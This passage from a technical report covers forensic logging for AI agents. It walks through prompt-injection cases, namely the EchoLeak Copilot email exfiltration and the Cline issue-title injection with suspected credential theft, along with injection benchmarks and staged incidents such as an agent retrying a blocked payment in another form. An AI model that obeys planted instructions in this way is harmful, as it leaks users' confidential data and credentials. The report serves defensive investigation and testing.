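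Even with the table, each reader gave 15 unjustified answers in the 64 cases. Some included a record that didn't belong, and others declined to answer despite sufficient evidence. The simple matching program made no such errors, so a company should use a program for these questions and keep a model for those a program can't answer. The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, with one answer per model and condition and no human investigators. The exact rates will differ elsewhere, but the distinction between a supported answer and a lucky one still applies.

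### Using a model to read the log

Hostile text in a log can mislead a language model that reads it. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, and Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, suggest precautions that lead to a workable set of rules:

- Give the model a read-only copy of the log, with no network access and no tools beyond those it needs to search.
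- Have the harness mark all logged content as untrusted data, escape it, and keep each field's source beside it.
- Require a record identifier and field for every claim, and have a program check them.
- Never let the model close a case on its own judgement.
- Treat its output as a hypothesis, and have a person check it against the stored text that the model received.

The last rule mentions the stored text because an email on screen may not show everything the model read. Pandey and Bhujang found that marking fields as untrusted helped but wasn't enough by itself. They tested one older model, and Breitinger and colleagues haven't yet tested most of their suggestions, so the human check matters most.

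### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw mentioned at the start, has a well-documented mechanism but no known victims. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public on 11 June. The attack began with an ordinary-looking email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then opened the address automatically.

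The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US vulnerability database scored it 7.5. These scores rate how much harm the flaw could do. The same analysis describes the attack as a controlled research demonstration and notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

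The demonstration showed that the email influenced Copilot in the researchers' own test. Whether anyone else used the flaw before May 2025 is still unknown. An employee would have had little reason to report an attack, because the email told Copilot not to mention it. The data also left through a Microsoft service, so a customer's network log might have shown only normal traffic to Microsoft. In a related ChatGPT case, *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from the provider's servers and could have left no trace on the customer's devices.

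Three kinds of crossing record could have settled the question. Content records would show which outside emails Copilot had retrieved. An email could have arrived without Copilot ever reading it. Manifests would show which calls had combined such an email with internal files. A record of each answer, including every web address in it and every automatic request that followed, would show what data had left. Microsoft could then search the addresses for text from those files. If the log had covered the whole period and the search found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence than having no known cases.

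### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had an actual compromise. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that on 21 December 2025 it added an agent to sort the issues that people filed on its GitHub page. Anyone could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Adnan Khan, who found the weakness and reported it on 1 January, gives his own account as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*. A third reconstruction, by Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, uses a public archive of GitHub activity. Together they give this sequence:

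| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 Jan 2026, 03:51 | An unknown account opens an issue whose title contains instructions for the agent; about five minutes later it closes the issue and changes the title to "user error" | Bargury |
| 31 Jan–3 Feb | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way | Khan |
| 9 Feb | Khan publishes the weakness; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but revokes the wrong publishing credential | Cline |
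| 17 Feb, 11:26 | Someone uses the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool | Cline |
| 17 Feb, 19:23 | Cline publishes a corrected version | Cline |

The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. Cline compared its releases with the source code and found no other unauthorised version, so it could limit the known damage to that version without knowing exactly what the agent had done.

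The public evidence is weaker on how the attacker got the credential. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker *could* have done through the agent and then discusses the stolen credential, but it cites no log of what the agent read or ran. Khan repeatedly got the same model to follow similar instructions in a copy of the project. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but writes that it is unclear whether the real attacker used it. Bargury is highly confident that the account that opened the issue was responsible for both the theft and the later release. The archive supports the claim that the account planted the instructions, but it doesn't show that the agent followed them or that the same person published the altered version three weeks later.

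Under the grades above, the planted issue's influence on the release is undetermined. The agent ran automatically on new issues, so exposure is likely, and Khan's tests make influence plausible. But he ran those tests on his own copy of the project, so they don't establish what the agent did on 28 January.

A content record would have kept the issue's author and its title as the agent read it, which matters because the attacker changed the title and the issue has since disappeared from GitHub. The manifest and tool-call record would have shown whether the agent received that title and which command it ran next. An operating-system monitor would have recorded what the command did. The remaining link is the storage that the sorting agent shared with the nightly release job, which had access to the credentials. A write record for the agent and a content record for the job would have shown whether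 anything passed between them. Cline may have some of this evidence, since it told Khan on 10 February that it was still reviewing past workflow activity, but it hasn't included any in its post-mortem.

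## Checking that the log would support an investigation

The Norwood investigation depended on having the manifest for every model call it needed. A company can check before an incident whether its log would be as complete by sending known content through the agent and comparing the log with what happened. Someone who didn't write the logging code should run the tests and set the pass marks before seeing any results.

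| Measure | Formula | What the tester compares the log with |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | crossings recorded / crossings made | The tester's own list, and counts from the mail server and the tools |
| Label accuracy | labels that match the reviewers' / labels checked | Independent reviewers |
| Link precision | correct links / links claimed | Scripted runs with known links |
| Link recall | true links found / all true links | The same runs |
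| Unsupported-finding rate | unsupported findings / all findings | The evidence cited for each finding |

### Sending marked content through every source

The tester sends harmless items through each source in the boundary table, using a copy of the system with a fake payment tool. Each item has its own random code, as in "Test item 7Q4K, no action needed". The items include ordinary emails, attachments, quoted sections of a colleague's message, supplier records, memory notes and tool descriptions. A few should be deliberately awkward, such as an email long enough for the harness to truncate or one with text hidden in its HTML.

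For outgoing crossings, a script can stand in for the model and request a fixed list of tool calls. The list should include several calls in one reply and a call with an invalid argument, because SWE-agent lost calls in those cases.

The tester has to count crossings using a source outside the harness. An email the agent never fetched hasn't crossed into the context, so the tester uses the mail server's access log to see which items the agent fetched. The codes let the tester match records to items one by one. Totals alone can mislead, since a harness that fails to record ten items and records ten others twice still produces the right number of records.

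A record can exist and still be useless. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, therefore pair a coverage rate with a second measure, record fidelity. If *F*ᵢ is the set of fields needed to reconstruct action *i*, *R*ᵢ is the set of fields in the log, and *n* is the number of actions that appear in the log at all, then:

fidelity = (1/*n*) Σ |*F*ᵢ ∩ *R*ᵢ| / |*F*ᵢ|

Suppose reconstructing a payment takes eight fields, and the log has only two of them, the tool's name and the time, for each of 100 payments. The capture rate is 100% and the fidelity is 25%. Average fidelity can also hide a serious gap. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. For example, a log without approvers' identities can't be used to check any rule about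 who must approve a payment.

The tester should also switch off logging for one channel and check that the closing statement marks that channel "not observed". This is worth testing because Nian and colleagues consider it an open measurement problem to distinguish a step that didn't happen from one that wasn't recorded.

### What 300 trials without a miss establish

Suppose the tester sends 300 emails and the log records all of them. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest miss rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is:

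*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 trials without a miss, which may be worth doing for a busy mailbox, because a 1% miss rate at 2,000 emails a day means 20 lost records a day.

The limit applies only to the channels tested, so 300 emails provide no evidence about web pages. If the tester instead divides the 300 trials equally among six channels, each gets 50, and the limit for any one channel is about 5.8%.

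Three hundred copies of one short message are closer to a single trial than to three hundred independent ones, because a converter that fails on a particular character set will handle all of them or none. A low miss rate on ordinary mail is also little evidence that the log would capture an email written by an attacker to exploit a known weak spot, such as the length at which the log cuts text, so each weak spot needs its own test.

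### Checking labels and links

Two reviewers each write down who could have written each item in the same sample of logged items. They can look at sharing permissions and edit histories but not at the harness's labels. If the reviewers often disagree, the label definitions need to be revised before anyone scores the harness.

The sample should include plenty of items from every label. If 190 of 200 items come from outsiders, a harness that labels everything "outsider" is still 95% accurate. The tester should separately report how many outsiders' items the harness gave a more trusted label, because those mistakes can hide an attack.

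To test link matching, the script that stands in for the model can copy a code from a chosen email into a chosen tool call, or into a note that a later run reads. The tester then knows every true link. Suppose there are 80, and the matching program reports 75, of which 72 are correct. Its precision is 72/75, or 96%, and its recall is 72/80, or 90%. The tester needs both figures because a program that reports very few links can have high precision but low recall.

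Links that claim influence are harder to score, because each one needs a replay. Even then, people can reasonably disagree about the right answer. One reviewer might count the bank's description of `instant_payment` as a cause of T3, and another might count only the email. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent tracing, suggest three ways to handle this:

- accept any set of links that fits the agreed conventions
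- score links one at a time and give less weight to contested ones
- score only the smallest set of links that explains the output under replay

They haven't settled on one. For an acceptance test, it seems simplest to score recorded links and influence links separately and leave contested links out of the pass mark.

A program can check the log without known answers by counting the times an agent used an item before it existed or after someone had withdrawn it. This check would have caught the sample memory entry from Chen and colleagues that is older than the file it came from.

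### Reconstructing a staged incident

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation hampered by an incomplete log. GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research summaries, had produced a summary with false information. Its log listed the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model, which let an analyst rule out a model error and manipulated web pages. The remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base, but the log didn't record which call had loaded it. The analyst found 1,895 calls in the source code that could have brought in outside content, and used the log to narrow them to 1,518. Checking those by hand would have taken hours.

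Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that reduced the list to a single correct candidate in each of eight test incidents, but it needs the source code and some labels from the developers. If the log had recorded the path when the agent read the file, the analyst could have gone straight to the suspect document.

In an acceptance test, one person stages an incident and another investigates it using the log, the boundary table and the decryption keys, with a time limit and no help from the application's developers. Needing the source code should count as a failure. The test materials also mustn't give the investigator clues, as a file called `injection_test_3` would. For its benchmark of faults in agent runs, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removed injection markers and any field that would reveal the answer, and kept the names of the storage folders out of the input.

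A useful set of staged cases would include:

- a planted instruction that the agent follows, and one that it reads and ignores
- a wrong payment with no attack at all
- a note that causes harm in a later run
- two tasks from the same employee running at once, which Mishra and Sharad showed an ordinary log can't separate
- a payment that a policy check blocks and the agent then retries in a different form
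- a case with a missing manifest, where the correct finding is "undetermined"

A grader checks every finding against the records cited for it. If an investigator reports 20 findings and the cited records don't establish three of them, the unsupported-finding rate is 15%. Those three count as unsupported even if they turn out to be true, because a reader can guess correctly without evidence, as Yun and colleagues found. An investigator who writes "undetermined" everywhere would score 0%, so the tester must also report how many of the answerable questions got a supported answer.

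A poor result may be the investigator's fault and not the log's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, have a good way to tell. For each fact in a staged attack, they check whether the log contains enough evidence, whether the investigator's searches returned it, and whether the report cites it. Suppose there are 20 facts, the log supports 16, the investigator finds the evidence for 12, and the report cites it for 9:

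9/20 = (16/20) × (12/16) × (9/12)

Better logging could improve only the first of those fractions. When they tested language models as investigators on ordinary security logs, the models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack steps that the logs supported, and cited enough for 25.0%.

Their results also show why a company should compare individual findings before and after a change to its logging. When the researchers removed all network logs, the share of supported steps with adequate citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the steps that the models had supported before lost that support, even though the remaining logs had enough evidence. Gains on other steps offset most of this loss in the overall figure. Testing with several investigators and several staged cases is therefore more reliable than testing with one of each.

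For a hosted assistant, the exercise should begin with a request to the vendor for the records, so that the team knows before a real loss how long it takes to get them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that outside investigators often depend on a provider's voluntary cooperation.

### Using injection benchmarks as test material

Prompt-injection benchmarks can supply much of what a staged incident needs. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), AgentDojo plants instructions in the tool outputs of workspace, Slack, travel and banking tasks. The banking part, which Yun and colleagues used, has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker tasks. It gives a tester a user request, planted text in a known place, and a simulated bank in which to check the outcome.

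GreyZone, from Zhou and colleagues, is more realistic and takes more work to set up. It has 46 scenarios in ten independently developed applications, and restores each application's state before every attempt. Its banking scenarios start counting new transactions only after the attacker's content is in place, so the attacker's preparations aren't mistaken for the agent's actions. An acceptance test needs the same precaution. For cases without an attacker, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilds publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm during ordinary tasks, and uses matched controls to test the suspected causes.

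The scores from these suites measure the agent and its defences, so they can't be used to judge a log. An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. An agent that ignores every planted instruction scores 0%, the best possible result, even if it keeps no log.

Failed attacks are good tests of the log because untrusted text can cross the trust boundary even when the agent doesn't act on it. In GreyZone, four automated attack services failed in all 14 scenarios for a banking assistant, a smart home and a server-management agent. The log should still contain the planted text each time one of those agents read it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that plants instructions in several kinds of content, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a file containing a request to enable remote access, identified the request as an injection and continued its work.

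An attempted attack doesn't always reach the agent. In 214 of Yun and colleagues' runs, the planned attack text never did, so a log that marked those runs as exposed to it would be wrong. The tester has to confirm each delivery separately and check the outcomes too. In another *INFUSE* run, a language-model judge classified the agent as compromised, while a rule-based check found no attacker commit, changed credential or stolen file.

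### What published evaluations leave out

No published benchmark can replace these tests yet. *From Agent Traces to Trust* surveys 71 works and lists the benchmarks among them in a 25-row catalogue. None of these benchmarks evaluates the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs, through memory, to the agent's actions and any later repairs. Many have labelled claims, tool calls or attacks, but they mostly lack a set of correct links between the steps of a run and a test of whether those links help anyone undo the damage. According to the survey, trace completeness and dependency coverage also have no agreed definitions, so the formulas for capture and link recall above are practical choices, not a standard.

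The survey found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems it compares don't mention signing or other protection against later changes. Nian and colleagues reviewed a different set of approaches and found only two with any such protection. Some systems may have protection that their descriptions don't mention, and Agent Flight Recorder shows that it is feasible.

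The survey lists several limits on these findings. The search started from 15 works and followed citations, so a system missing from the tables may still exist. The benchmark coding had no independent second coder, and the survey gives no figure for agreement. Seventeen of the 71 works are preprints without peer review, concentrated in runtime enforcement, information flow and observability, the areas closest to trust-boundary logging.

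Newer benchmarks cover parts of the chain. *RECON* (2026) tests agents' memory with questions whose answers come from a graph of typed links, including dependence, revision and invalidation. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether an agent asserts more than its source supports. Its 1,575 questions are set in 250 invented worlds, where some characters saw an event and others only heard a rumour. Both benchmarks test how a model uses information about sources, rather than testing a company's log. *APTInvestBench* is closest in method to a test of a company's log, but its logs don't come from agents.

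The gap also appears in finance, where there are strong reasons to keep good records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) checked studies of trading agents for five items: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to its intent, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three.

### When to test again

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. These changes should trigger a retest:

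| Change | What it can break | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The tool's description and results may have no label, and old sources can now reach a new sink | Marked content through the tool; the boundary table |
| A new connector to a data source | It may discard the author's details, or get the wrong default label | Marked content from each type of author; the label review |
| A new way of shortening context | Manifests may list text that the model no longer receives, and summaries may lose their links | The `rebuilds` check; links that pass through a summary |
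| A model update | The new model may send several tool calls at once or use the provider's own search | Outgoing calls with the real model; one staged incident |
| A change to the log's format | Searches and matching programs may miss renamed fields | All the link tests |

Ying and colleagues set a strict version of the last rule for AgentTriage. A new kind of agent needs only a new adapter, but any change to the shared event vocabulary requires rechecking every supported agent.

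A provider can change the model behind a name without notice, so the logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both the model that the harness requested and the one that the provider reports. A company can compare the two automatically. It can also send a few marked items through each channel every day, which is far too few to measure a 1% miss rate but enough to show by the next morning that a connector has stopped logging altogether.
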